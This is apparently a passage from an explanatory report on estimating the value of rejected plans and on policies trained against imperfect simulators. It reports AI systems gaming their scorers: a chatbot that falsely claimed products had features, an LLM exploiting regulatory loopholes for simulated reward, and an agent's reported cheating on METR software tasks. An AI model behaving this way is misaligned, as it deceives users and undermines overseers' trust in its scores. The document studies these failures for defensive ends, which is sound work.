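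One remedy is to include plans that the operator did carry out and reward the judges for how closely their scores on those plans match the real results. If the judges can't tell which plans were carried out, they have a reason to score all of them accurately.

### Treating agreement as an outcome

Having a panel review every rejected plan takes a lot of expert time, but the selectors' past decisions already reflect expert judgment. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* records a missing outcome as a failure when experts would consistently reject the case. It finds these cases by fitting a model that predicts whether a selector would accept a case, then picking those with a predicted chance of acceptance below 5%.

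When the 2018 paper applied this method to calls to a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overall performance didn't change. The model rarely predicted with high confidence that staff would decide against an investigation, so there were few outcomes to fill in.

In *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) estimate whether experts agree when usually only one of them sees each case. A model trained on the experts' decisions might make a confident prediction that reflects only the habits of one person who handles all cases of that kind. For each prediction, the researchers therefore calculate how much it would change if one expert's decisions counted slightly more. They treat the experts as agreeing only if no single expert or small group has a large influence on the prediction.

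They tested this on emergency-room records, with 20 simulated experts deciding which patients needed priority. The recorded outcome was hospital admission, which misses some patients who need priority, such as those in severe pain. The figures below are the probability that a model ranks a random patient who needs priority above a random patient who doesn't, so 0.5 is chance.

| Simulated experts | Model trained on outcomes only | Model that also uses expert agreement |
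|---|---|---|
| Random on one group of patients, accurate on the rest | 0.796 | 0.858 |
| Half of them turn away every woman | 0.795 | 0.816 |
| All turn away 80% of the women who need priority | 0.795 | 0.807 |
| All turn away every woman | 0.795 | 0.602 |

Partial prejudice did little harm because the method copies only near-unanimous decisions, but it copied unanimous prejudice in full. No test on the records alone can distinguish unanimous prejudice from unanimous expertise. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest checking how much the method changes the gap between two groups' selection rates. The change was 0.588 when the prejudice was unanimous and between 0.104 and 0.210 in three milder cases. A large change is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove prejudice, because the experts may be correcting a real flaw in the recorded outcomes.

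The method assumes that experts reject a case because they expect it to fail, but a selector choosing one of eight plans must reject seven, even if some are good. In the migration example, selectors always use A's plan on hard servers, so the method would count all of B's plans for those servers as failures. It would estimate the value of "always use B" at 0.72 instead of the true 0.78, and the operator would keep A, whose value is 0.74. The operator could avoid this by having selectors record which plans they expected to fail and which they merely liked less.

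### Feedback after a simulated outcome

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) instead show judges an outcome on purpose. They studied chatbots that advise people on products, restaurants and online courses. Such chatbots often learn from ratings that users give at the end of a conversation, before anyone knows whether the advice was good. In their method, a language model simulates what happens after the user acts on the advice, and the judge gives feedback only after seeing the simulated outcome.

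In each of the three settings, the chatbot knew the price and eight features of three options. The user had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and needed to ask the chatbot which options met it. The user then picked one option or none. A judge compared two such conversations and chose the one with the better service. Liang and colleagues collected 10,000 comparisons per setting for training. Llama-3.1-70B, a language model, played the user, simulated the outcomes and judged the conversations.

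The user's true utility was measured separately, as 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying an option that lacked the required feature. For a suitable purchase, it was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid.

With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell. In the product setting, one model scored 0.97 for satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1, but its true utility was −0.71. It had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. When the same model was trained on feedback given after simulated outcomes, it scored 0.41 for satisfaction and +0.18 for true utility. The other two settings showed the same pattern.

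Liang and colleagues argue that this works even if the simulated outcomes are sometimes wrong, as long as the chatbot's words can't influence them. They therefore leave the conversation out of the simulator's input. Suppose a suitable purchase scores +1 and an unsuitable one −1, and the simulator is wrong about a product's features 20% of the time, whatever the chatbot said. A lie that leads to an unsuitable purchase then scores 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 1 = −0.6 on average, and honest advice that leads to a suitable one scores +0.6. Honest advice scores higher as long as the simulator is right more than half the time. With immediate feedback, the lie may score higher, because the judge can rely only on the chatbot's description of the product.

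One experiment supports this. When the chatbot's own, much smaller model simulated the outcomes less accurately, true utility was +0.12 instead of +0.18, still far above −0.71. The paper's formal proof covers how far ahead the judge has to see, but not errors in the simulated outcomes.

Liang and colleagues also tested the trained chatbots with 200 people, who chose among products in ten scenarios. Half the participants used a chatbot trained on immediate feedback, and the other half used one trained with simulated outcomes. Participants rated the service before and after learning whether their choice met the requirement.

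| Chatbot trained on | Rating before (1–5) | Rating after (1–5) | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Feedback after simulated outcomes | 3.69 | 3.71 | +0.43 | 23% |

The ratings before the result were almost the same, so they could not be used to tell which chatbot was better. The regret rate depends on how many buyers chose to return the product. These participants tested the finished chatbots, but all the training feedback came from a language model. The researchers compared that model's judgments with the majority view of 30 people in each of ten scenarios, and they agreed every time. With only ten scenarios, the true agreement rate could still be about 75%.

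In one failure, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two options had them, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot trained with simulated outcomes mentioned only the $950 one. The customer chose it because it was the only one they knew met the requirement. In this version of the method, the judge was not told about the options the customer had turned down. Showing the judge every option's features would have exposed the omission.

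To compare plans, the operator would therefore have to show the judge a simulated result for each one. This would also remove the asymmetry in ordinary reviews, where only A's plan has a result. But one simulated run per plan isn't enough to score a single job. In the hidden-fault example, A fails on half of the hard migrations and B succeeds on 18% of them, so B succeeds while A fails in 9% of paired runs. A judge prone to outcome bias would prefer B in those cases. The judge should see each plan's success rate over many runs.

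A migration simulator also has to read the plan, whereas a shopping simulator needs only the product the customer bought. The operator can give the migration simulator the plan's steps and leave out the proposer's claims about them, such as "this copy method has never lost a record". But the proposer still writes the steps, and can choose ones that the simulator wrongly predicts will work.

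## Why the best-scoring rejected plan is overrated

Suppose a job has ten rejected plans, each of which would have succeeded 50% of the time, and an unbiased estimator scores them with random errors that have a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest of the ten scores averages about 0.58, and with 100 such plans it would average about 0.625. This happens even if nobody tries to game the estimator, because the top-scoring plan is usually one with a large positive error.

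If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the factor e_K from the machine-learning forecasts applies here too. It is 1.54 for ten plans and 2.51 for 100. Multiplying it by 0.05 gives an excess in the top score of 0.077 for ten plans and 0.125 for 100.

This is called the *winner's curse*, after auctions, where the bidder who most overestimates an item's value tends to win it and pay too much. In a 2006 *Management Science* paper, James Smith and Robert Winkler described the same effect in decision analysis and called it the optimizer's curse.

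The winner's curse can make a good selector look bad. Suppose eight plans each have a 50% chance of success, one of them runs, and the scores are noisy enough that the best score among the seven rejected plans averages 0.57. A reviewer who compares that average with the 50% success rate of the plans that ran will conclude that the selector usually misses a plan that is 7 percentage points better, although no such plan exists.

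Picking the top-scoring plan still makes sense when the plans' true success rates differ. If those rates vary around 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the scoring errors have the same standard deviation, the best-scoring of ten plans gets a score of about 0.61 but has a true success rate of about 0.55. The operator expects to gain 11 percentage points over an average plan but gains about 5.

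Plans with noisier scores also reach the top more often. Suppose ten plans would each succeed half the time. Five resemble plans in the log and have scoring errors of 0.02, while five are unlike anything in it and have errors of 0.10. On average, the highest score is 0.52 among the familiar plans and 0.62 among the unfamiliar ones. The top-scoring rejected plan is therefore likely to be one for which the estimator had little data.

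### Policies chosen to maximise an estimate

Importance weighting is unbiased for any policy fixed in advance, but not for a policy chosen because its estimate was high. Suppose a lottery picks A's or B's plan with equal probability for each of 1,000 migrations, and every migration has a 50% chance of success whichever plan runs. Software then searches for the policy with the highest estimate, choosing a plan separately for each migration. It picks the logged plan wherever the migration succeeded and the other plan wherever it failed. The 500 or so successes get a weight of 2 and the failures get 0, so the policy's estimated success rate is about 100%, although its true rate is 50%.

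Adith Swaminathan and Thorsten Joachims wrote about this problem, known as *propensity overfitting*, in 2015. Liu, Flet-Berliac and Brunskill (2022), in *Offline Policy Optimization with Eligible Actions*, show that a search can also raise the estimate by avoiding cases with poor results. In their example, half of the situations offer a reward of 1 for one action and 0 for the rest. In the other half, every action loses either 1 or 5. The best possible policy averages 0. If a small log contains only one positive reward, a policy can repeat that action and choose unlogged actions everywhere else. Its self-normalised estimate is then 1, because the success is the only record that matches its choices. In the losing situations, it may pick an action that loses 5 instead of 1.

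For migrations, the overall average weight may not reveal this. If the weights average 1.25 on the 800 routine jobs and 0 on the 200 hard ones, the overall average is exactly 1, as it should be. The operator needs to check the average for each kind of job.

Holding back half of the log for testing catches some of these policies. For example, the policy fitted to coin flips would score about 50% on new jobs. But a policy that avoids the logged plan on every hard job may do the same in the held-back half and keep its inflated score. Liu and colleagues point out that penalising noisy estimates may not help either, because avoiding a small group of cases hardly changes the noise. Their method allows only actions that the log contains for similar situations, so the operator can't use a plan that nobody has tried on a similar job.

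*Offline Contextual Bandits with Overparameterized Models* (Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues, 2021) examines why large neural networks are especially prone to this when they learn a policy directly from weighted results. A network that can fit every record learns a different policy each time the lottery picks different plans, even though the best policy stays the same. Fitting an outcome model first avoids this, because the correct prediction for a plan is the same whether or not that plan ran. In the paper's experiments with large networks, this approach produced better policies, but the estimate of a good policy's value can still be too high.

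### A 60% gain where no gain was possible

Bastani and colleagues searched ten years of *Management Science* for studies that fitted a model to data, used it to choose decisions and reported the resulting gain. They found 55, of which 53 estimated the gain with an outcome model. In 35 of those, the same model chose the policy and scored it. Nine studies reported confidence intervals, but none of the intervals accounted for the search for the best policy.

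A simulation of refugee resettlement tested how large the error could be. In resettlement, an agency assigns arriving refugees to cities, and software recommends the assignments that should lead to the most jobs. In the simulation, half of a refugee's chance of finding work came from personal characteristics and half from the location. The two parts added together and every location was full, so sending one refugee to a better city meant sending another to a worse one, and no policy could beat random assignment.

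Researchers trained models on 33,000 simulated refugees, used them to assign 1,000 more among 43 locations, and repeated the assignment step 250 times. No assignment could raise employment in the simulation, but boosted decision trees, the type of model in a well-known 2018 study by Kirk Bansak's team, predicted a rise of around 60%. Two other types of model predicted smaller false gains, though these were larger in other versions of the simulation. Published studies of real refugee data had reported gains of 22 to 75%, so the outcome model could produce results of that size even without a real gain.

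Importance weighting was right on average, but its individual estimates were too noisy to be useful. If all 43 locations were equally likely, only about 23 of the 1,000 refugees would have gone to the recommended city by chance. An employment rate of 34% measured on 23 people has a standard error of about 10 points. Bastani and colleagues call this the "medium data" problem, in which there are enough records to fit a model that looks accurate but too few to show by weighting that it is wrong.

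### Why the usual safeguards fail together

Researchers often defend an outcome model by showing that it is accurate, that past decisions were randomly assigned, or that they scored the policy with a second model fitted to separate data. Bastani and colleagues prove that all three together are not enough, and their first proof is easy to restate for migrations.

Suppose each plan sets the share of the network to use for copying data. The amount copied rises in proportion to this share, reaches its maximum of 1 at 99%, and drops to zero at 100% because the network fails. The share in past plans was random, and the number of records is unlimited. A straight line fits the records well, with a typical error of 0.06. But the line keeps rising, so the software picks 100% and predicts an amount of 0.995 when the true amount is 0. A second line fitted to new records has the same slope and gives the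 same wrong prediction.

A more flexible model could represent the drop, but flexible models need regularisation, and the second proof shows that regularisation can cause the same problem. Suppose the result depends only on how easy the server is to migrate, and almost every past job ran A's plan. In that log, "ease" and "ease when A's plan ran" are nearly identical columns, so the data can hardly separate their effects. Ridge regression, a common form of regularisation, splits the effect evenly between them.

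The fitted model is accurate on the logged jobs. But for B's plans it uses only half of the effect of ease, so it predicts that B copes better with hard servers. The software therefore gives B all the hard jobs. If ease follows a bell curve and each standard deviation of ease adds b to the result, the software reports a gain of about 0.2b per job, while the true gain is zero.

Accuracy on logged jobs is a poor guide here because the search moves towards rare cases, where an error hardly affects the average. Random assignment removes hidden confounders but leaves these cases rare. A second sample doesn't help either, because it corrects only errors that vary between samples, and these are the same in every sample. If B kept a fixed share of the jobs, more data would eventually correct the ridge regression's errors, but never the straight-line model's.

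### Estimates for real refugees

Bastani and colleagues did not claim that the real matching policies were useless. They shared their criticism with Bansak's team before publishing it, and the team responded with new estimates. In *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*, Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026) applied weighting and doubly robust methods to real placements by Global Refuge, a US resettlement agency. About 34% of the refugees found work under the actual placements. The table gives the estimated gains in percentage points, with 95% intervals, from the simplest version of each analysis.

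| Method | Data from the 2018 study | Placements in 2016, new models |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome model | 13.2 | 8.4 |
| Doubly robust | 9.6 (−4.5 to 23.6) | 8.5 (0.0 to 17.0) |
| Self-normalised weighting | 14.2 (−0.4 to 28.8) | 4.3 (−7.0 to 15.7) |

In both columns the outcome model's estimate lies between the other two, so there is no sign that it was consistently too high. But the intervals are wide enough that a large winner's curse is possible. The team tried ten combinations of data, assumptions and assignment methods, and six of the 30 intervals extended below zero. All ten combinations used data from two overlapping groups of refugees, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among ten separate tests.

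Bansak and colleagues suggest that regularisation may have made their models cautious, by understating how much the right city matters to a given refugee. In the ridge regression example, regularisation created a false difference between plans. It can therefore push the estimate either way, so an operator can't assume that a regularised model is conservative.

A randomised trial provides a better check. *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2026) covers about 2,000 refugee cases in Switzerland between 2020 and 2023. Half got a recommended canton from the matching algorithm, and half got one drawn at random under the same quotas. Neither the placement officers nor the refugees knew which method had been used. Over three years, adults in the random group worked in 22.3% of months, and adults in the algorithm's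 group worked in 2.2 percentage points more (interval 0.05 to 4.33).

The 2018 study predicted from older Swiss records that matching would raise third-year employment from 15% to 26%, a gain of 11 points. On the closest measure in the trial, employment three years after placement, the gain was 4.6 points (interval 0.8 to 8.5). The winner's curse may explain part of the shortfall, but the matching task in the trial was also harder. The algorithm had to place cases one at a time with less information about each refugee, and quotas kept it from concentrating any nationality in particular cantons.

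The team also compared the trial's results with the model's predictions for the placements that officers actually made. For cases placed in 2022 and 2023, the model predicted a gain of 3.0 points, and the trial found 3.9 (interval 1.1 to 6.7). The model also predicted a gain for 2020 and 2021, but the trial detected none. In those years, the model could hardly distinguish among its top-ranked cantons, where it sent most people. Bansak and colleagues attribute this to the pandemic, which they had warned about in their analysis plan. But they had not specified the split by period in advance, so the close match for the later years is partly a selected result too.

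### Backtests and the number of attempts

The Swiss team calls its estimate from past records a backtest. Traders use the same word for testing a trading rule on past prices, and they can test many rules because prices are easy to get. Suppose a trader tests 100 worthless rules on five years of prices. Each rule's yearly return has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, so its five-year average has a standard deviation of about 4.5 points. The best of the 100 rules will typically show a return of about 11% a year.

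That result is 2.5 standard errors above zero. A single worthless rule would do that well only 0.6% of the time, but at least one of 100 independent worthless rules would do so 46% of the time. A simple correction is to divide the acceptable chance of a false alarm by the number of rules tested. To keep that chance at 5% across all 100 rules, each must pass a test at the 0.05% level, which here means a return of at least 14.7% a year.

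The correction makes it harder to find rules that really work. A rule with a true return of 10% a year would pass only about 15% of the time. If many of the 100 rules are near-copies of each other, the correction is stricter than it needs to be.

The correction also requires a complete count of the attempts. If a proposer scores 100 drafts in a copy of the operator's simulator and submits the best, the operator sees one plan with one score and has no way to know that the score needs a correction for 100 attempts.

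### What the remedies cost

One remedy is to choose the plan with one set of data and score it with another. In the earlier example, where the true success rates of ten plans varied by 0.05, using half the data for each step raises the error from 0.05 to about 0.07. The winner's second score is right on average, but its true success rate is about 0.54 instead of 0.55. The second set also no longer gives an unbiased score once the operator uses it to choose between plans. If both scores come from the same simulator, they share its systematic errors.

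The records used to choose a policy have to be separate from those used to score it. In Li's tests, when the same records were used for both, refitting only the outcome model on separate records made the doubly robust estimate more optimistic. Choosing the policy itself on separate records reduced the bias by 58 to 92% across eight settings where the true value was known, seven of which used the same people's characteristics. But this method estimates the value of policies learned from parts of the log, while the operator would deploy one learned from all of it.

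A second remedy is to shrink each score towards the average. If the plans' true values vary as much as the errors do, the operator should halve each score's distance from the average. This turns the winner's 0.61 into 0.55, which is the winner's true value on average. But to choose the right amount of shrinkage, the operator needs to know how much the plans' true values vary, and that requires real results. Statisticians have developed other corrections for picking the winner, but according to Bastani and colleagues, these generally assume unbiased estimates. That assumption holds when the operator compares a few plans that would each apply to everybody, but usually not when a model tailors the plan to each case.

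Another option is to rank plans by a lower confidence bound, which is the estimated score minus a multiple of its standard error. In the example of familiar and unfamiliar plans, subtracting two standard errors leaves the best familiar plan with 0.48 and the best unfamiliar one with 0.42. The operator no longer favours a plan because its score is noisy, but will usually pass over an unfamiliar plan even if its true success rate is 0.60. The multiple also has to increase with the number of plans. Subtracting 1.64 standard errors gives a 5% chance that the bound for a single plan is too high, but keeping a 5% chance that any of ten bounds is too high requires subtracting about 2.6. The bound doesn't correct systematic errors, because standard errors don't measure them.

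Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025), in *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, instead choose policies whose improvement a later test is likely to confirm. Suppose B's plans succeed 90% of the time and A's 80%. In the log, a lottery chose B half the time on 2,000 jobs and only 2% of the time on another 2,000. An operator could switch to B on just the first group or on all 4,000 jobs.

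| Policy | True gain in success rate | Expected gain in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| Use B on the first 2,000 jobs | 2.5 points | 2.4 |
| Use B on all 4,000 jobs | 7.4 points | 1.0 |

Using B everywhere is about three times as good, but importance weighting would usually fail to confirm the gain, because each run of B in the second group gets a weight of 50. A policy that uses B only in the first group would usually pass the test. Bastani and colleagues prove that the policy with the strongest expected evidence stays close to the selector's existing rule, and that moving further from that rule for a larger gain always weakens the evidence. Their formula also gives the strongest expected evidence for any policy from a given log, so an operator can find out before the test whether it is worth running. This method suits gradual changes. It will rarely select a plan that selectors almost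 never ran, however good the plan is, because the log contains too few results to confirm the gain.

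## Proposers trained against the estimator

The winner's curse makes the best of ten scores too high even when nobody has tried to raise it. If the operator also rewards proposers for high scores, each round of training moves their plans towards whatever the estimator scores highly, whether or not that helps in reality. *Model exploitation* occurs when a plan's simulated or predicted score improves but its real results stay the same or get worse.

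This can happen even when the estimator isn't badly wrong. Suppose an hour of rehearsal raises a migration's true success rate by 3 percentage points and an hour of monitoring raises it by 1 point, but the operator's simulator estimates these gains at 1 and 2 points. A proposer's plan starts with 8 hours of rehearsal and 4 of monitoring, and a plan can have at most 20 hours in total. Each round of training makes the one-hour change that raises the simulator's score most.

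For eight rounds the proposer fills the spare hours with monitoring, which adds 16 points to the simulated success rate and 8 to the true one. After that it can only replace rehearsal with monitoring, and each swap raises the simulated rate by 1 point and lowers the true rate by 2. After eight swaps the simulated rate is 24 points higher than at the start and the true rate is 8 points lower. The simulated rate rose in all 16 rounds, including the eight that lowered the true rate, even though the simulator correctly gave both activities a positive effect.

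Wang, Wang and colleagues warn in *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) that a learned simulator may be useful for ranking policies but unsafe for training them. PrimeSim ranked eight fixed policies correctly, but Davies and colleagues count a single successful-looking frame as success. A policy trained against that rule could learn to produce misleading frames, which a fixed policy is not being optimized to do.

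### When a simulator reverses the true order

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a simulator as safe if no policy scores higher than another in the simulator while doing worse in reality, and as exploitable otherwise. The simulator in the earlier example is exploitable because it scored a 20-step plan above a better five-step plan.

The main theorem assumes that the available policies include every small adjustment to the probability of each action in each state, at least around some starting policy. Every simulator is then exploitable unless it ranks all these policies exactly as reality does or gives them all the same score. The reason is the same as in the example of rehearsal and monitoring. At any policy, some direction of change raises the simulated value fastest, and some direction raises the true value fastest. If the two directions differ, some small change raises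 the simulated value and lowers the true value. The paper proves that if they agree at every policy, the two rankings are identical.

The problem remains even if the proposer is restricted to nearly optimal policies, or to policies that almost always choose the same action in each state. The proof assumes a finite number of states and actions, and it doesn't strictly cover neural networks, because their shared weights can't adjust every probability independently, although a large network has a great deal of freedom.

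The definition adapts one that Skalse and colleagues gave for reward hacking in 2022. They compared two reward functions in the same environment, while the 2026 paper compares two environments with the same reward function. The results for large sets of policies match, and the new theorem includes the older one as a special case. For a finite set of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues proved that a designer can always find an imperfect but useful reward function that never reverses the true order. The 2026 paper adds a missing condition to that proof and shows by counterexample that simulators have no such guarantee. A policy's value is a weighted sum of rewards, which a designer can adjust freely, but it depends in a more complicated way on a simulator's probabilities, which must add up to 1.

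A simulator may therefore correctly rank eight finished plans for an operator choosing among them, but the theory offers no general way to guarantee it. The theorem also does not show that training will find a reversed pair, or how much the operator would lose if it did. According to the paper, small, rare reversals are unlikely to matter much in practice.

It therefore also derives a limit on the size of reversals. Let δ be the largest gap between the real and simulated probabilities of any event at the next step. Let h be the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly how many steps ahead rewards still matter. If each step's reward is between 0 and 1, a policy's total value is at most h. Solving the paper's formula for the size of the reversal gives

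ε = δh(h − 1) / (1 + δ(h − 1))

If one policy is better than another by more than ε in reality, it cannot be worse by more than ε in the simulator. With an error of δ = 0.01 at each step and a horizon of 11 steps, ε is 1 on a scale from 0 to 11. With a horizon of 100 steps, ε is about 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. The bound is tight, so in the worst case a simulator with this error can strongly favor a far worse long plan.

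### Robots that fell only outside their simulators

*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) examines the Robotic World Model, a neural network that predicts how a four-legged robot called ANYmal D will move. Singh rebuilt the model and trained new versions on the developers' published recordings, which contain 200 seconds of walking. The new versions were accurate on held-out recordings. Singh then trained walking policies inside them, using 4,096 simulated robots that each took 100 steps per update. Over 500 updates, a policy had about 205 million simulated steps in which to find the simulator's errors.

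In three of these simulators, the finished policies fell in at most 0.2% of 512 simulated episodes. When Singh ran them for 80 episodes each in a physics model, they fell in every one. Their simulated returns were 3.79 to 5.13. A policy trained in the developers' released simulator had a lower simulated return, 2.07, but fell in only 10% of its physics episodes. Returns from different simulators aren't strictly comparable, but an operator who chose the policy with the highest return would have picked one that fell in every physics episode.

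The robot never fell in the recordings, so the simulators had no examples of falling to learn from. Even when Singh gave them the true history of a robot about to fall, they predicted the fall in at most 12% of cases. Training also took the policies to states and commands 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the recordings as those of the developers' own policy. Singh describes this as reinforcement learning finding the region where the simulator is wrong in the policy's favour.

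"Physics" here means a simulator, not a real robot. Singh had no graphics processor to run Isaac Lab, the simulator that produced the recordings, so Singh built a model of ANYmal D by hand in MuJoCo, another physics simulator. The developers' own policy fell in only 1 of 80 episodes there, so the model was good enough for a competent policy to walk in. But the model was still rough. When Singh replayed recorded commands in it, its error after 100 steps was larger than if it had predicted that the robot wouldn't move at all. Some of the falls may therefore come from differences between the two simulators, but those differences can't easily explain why one policy usually stayed up and three never did.

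More data didn't solve the problem. Singh generated 6 million steps in the MuJoCo model, including random motion, and trained new simulators on them. These used a common safeguard to discourage the policy from entering unfamiliar states. They made several predictions at once and lowered the reward when the predictions disagreed. In one simulator, the penalty outweighed any reward for walking, so the policy learned to end the episode immediately, and the average episode shrank from 228 steps to 1. Singh blames this partly on mistakes in the simulators' design, including too little training.

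Singh also made 18 copies of the released simulator and trained each briefly on MuJoCo data. All 18 became more accurate at predicting one and eight steps ahead, but the policies trained in 13 of them mostly failed to walk. The three copies with the smallest one-step error all failed. Running the developers' trusted policy inside each copy was a better check. How well it walked there had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with the results of newly trained policies. All the copies came from one simulator, so this check may measure only how far each had moved from the original. The audit is also one person's work on one robot, and its main planned comparisons of the checks were inconclusive.

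A log of successful migrations is poor data for building a simulator that will train proposers. If the selector always avoided risky cutovers, the simulator may be unable to predict that one will fail.

### Training the simulator against an adversary

Developers usually train a simulator to predict accurately on average over the recorded data. In *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) propose training it to minimise the largest gap between any policy's real and simulated values. Training is a game in which an adversary looks for the policy with the largest gap and the simulator is updated to reduce that gap.

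If that worst gap is 5 percentage points, a proposer trained in the simulator ends up with a plan at most 10 points worse than the best one. The simulator may overrate the proposer's final plan by up to 5 points and underrate the best plan by up to 5. It can still rank a worse plan above a better one, but only when their true values differ by 10 points or less.

Finding the worst policy directly is difficult, so Dann and colleagues reward an adversary for reaching situations where the simulator is wrong. The reward is the simulator's error at each step, as estimated by a *critic*, a network that learns to tell real next states from simulated ones. The algorithm then collects real data in those situations, retrains the simulator and repeats. Dann and colleagues prove that the worst gap in value is at most a constant times the largest total error an adversary can collect.

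Guarantees from a fixed log depend on how well the log covers the plans a proposer might write. Suppose risky cutovers make up 2% of the steps in the log but 60% of the steps in some plan, 30 times as large a share. An estimator with an average error of 0.01 on the log could then have an average error of 0.30 on that plan. If the log contains no risky cutovers, the error on the log places no limit on the error on the plan.

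In five simulated control tasks, Dann and colleagues' method reduced prediction errors by factors of 1.55 to 2.20 in the regions where small mistakes matter most. Some of that gain comes from better data, because their method could collect new data in those regions, while the comparison simulator learned only from the original data, which underrepresented them. A second experiment was fairer because both methods collected a million steps in the target environment. Policies trained entirely in the adversarially trained simulator came close to the best possible result in all four tasks, while the comparison method failed in three. The target environment was again MuJoCo, not a physical machine.

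This method requires carrying out plans chosen because the simulator is likely to be wrong about them. An operator could do that on a test network but hardly with customers' databases. *HaWMPO* (2026) describes a method for robots that needs no extra real runs during training. It uses a separate model to detect unrealistic parts of a simulated run and reduces their influence on the reward, but the proposer may also learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

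### Plans written for a simulated society

Proposers that write their plans in words have more ways to influence the score. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) built 72 simulated settings governed by rules, such as airline ticketing and drug patents. In 32 of them, the researchers removed amendments that regulators had made to close real loopholes. A language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, read the rules and the scoring system and wrote plans to earn as many points as possible, with no instruction to look for loopholes. A second model, Gemini 3 Flash, read each plan, identified which listed actions it involved, worked out their effects and calculated the score, which became the first model's reward.

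Over ten rounds of six plans per setting, the trained model's plans exploited 61% of the loopholes that regulators had closed. About 91% of the strategies it found matched one of the real amendments. Sampling 60 plans from the untrained model uncovered 54% of the loopholes. In the 20 fictional settings, sampling uncovered 61%, compared with 52% for training. The model's original training data may have included descriptions of the real loopholes, since they appear in public documents.

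After each success, the researchers added a rule to close the loophole. In five settings they continued for 100 rounds, and new loopholes kept appearing long after the best scores had stopped rising. Some later plans kept the original trick but adapted their wording to the new rule. Raising penalties by up to 20 times delayed the first loophole but hardly reduced the total number of loopholes. An operator who corrects an estimator one exploited error at a time could face the same problem.

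A high score in this experiment could mean that the model had found a real gap in the rules or wording that misled the simulator. To distinguish these, Liu and colleagues formed 441 pairs of plans, each pair written for the same prompt, with one plan that had scored points and one that hadn't. They showed the policy model each pair in both orders and asked which plan would score higher. It was right only 53.7% of the time, mostly because it tended to choose the first plan. Liu and colleagues conclude that the model can't reliably anticipate the simulator, which suggests that its plans aren't simply exploiting the simulator's biases.

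This is weak evidence. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earned a reward, so a model can learn a trick without being able to recognise it in someone else's plan. The result also counts almost as much against the explanation that the model understood the gaps in the rules, because such a model should also have been able to pick the better plan. The matches with real amendments are better evidence that many of the loopholes exist outside the simulator. People who checked the simulator's reading of the plans mostly accepted it, but both annotators agreed with it only 74% of the time for plans in which the simulator had recorded at least one action. Scoring the plans again with a different simulator or a panel of experts would be a stronger test.

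*LOGIGEN* (2026) trained two agents to serve customers played by a language model. One agent's customers gave almost the same replies each time, while the other's customers varied their replies more. The agent with predictable customers earned higher training rewards and reached them sooner, but its performance on a separate benchmark declined. The other agent's benchmark performance stayed steady or improved, and eventually overtook the first agent's. Varying the customers' replies therefore helped, but training rewards alone would have favored the worse agent.

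*EnvSimBench* (2026) tests how accurately language models predict the effect of one action in a simulated software environment, because prediction errors would give agents the wrong rewards. Such a test can rule out a poor simulator, but in the ANYmal audit, a model's one-step accuracy didn't indicate whether policies trained in it would work.

### Frontier agents and their scorers

An agent may exploit even a scoring system it was not trained on. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. OpenAI reviewed and approved METR's report before publication.

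METR measures an AI system's *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that the system completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR normally counts an attempt as a failure if the model breaks the rules or exploits a loophole. Sol's time horizon was about 11.3 hours under this rule, and over 270 hours if those attempts counted as successes. R&D World reports that excluding those attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, and that METR didn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

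These were test tasks with checkable results, and METR could at least look for cheating by examining what the agent had done. With a rejected plan, an operator has only the text and a score, and so has to detect exploitation by reading the text or by scoring the plan again with another estimator.

### Evidence that exploitation can stay limited

Some policies trained in imperfect simulators do work in reality. *WoVR+* (2026) trained a world model on 120 real-robot runs per task, then improved a robot policy with 50 updates inside that model and no further real data. The policy's average success rate on six physical tasks rose from 39.2% to 55.8%, with gains on every task. With 20 trials per task before and after, a rise of this size is unlikely to be due to chance.

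*WorldArena 2.0* (2026) compares seven world models as training environments for two tasks in the RoboTwin physics simulator. Training improved the policy in every configuration. The best success rates were 75.0% on one task, up from 43.8%, and 70.7% on the other, up from 55.1%. Training in RoboTwin itself worked better. In a small test on a physical robot, policies trained in two of the world models completed 25% and 30% of a task's stages, compared with 10% without this training.

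These studies show that a policy can gain more from training in a simulator than it loses to the simulator's errors. But both started with policies that could already do part of the task, and training in *WoVR+* was short. In the rehearsal example, the first eight rounds also brought a real improvement, and the losses came later. The *WorldArena 2.0* scores are the best that each policy reached during training, as measured in RoboTwin, so they would not show any later decline, and an operator with only the world model's scores couldn't tell when to stop training.

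The released ANYmal simulator supports the same cautious conclusion. This imperfect simulator produced policies that could walk, but they fell in 31 to 45% of episodes in Singh's later tests.

### How exposed each estimator is

How easily a proposer can exploit an estimator depends on what inputs the estimator uses, how many attempts the proposer gets, and whether its earlier plans affect later scores.

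| Source of the score | What it reads | Attempts | Effect of the proposer's earlier plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted real results | The result and the chance of selection | One per job | Only through real results |
| Outcome model | Recorded features of the plan | One per plan, or many with a copy | Through the log, at each refit |
| Hand-built simulator | The plan's steps | Many with a copy | None |
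| World model | The plan's steps | Many with a copy | Through the log, at each retraining |
| Language-model forecast | The whole text | Many, because forecasts are cheap | Through any past results it receives |
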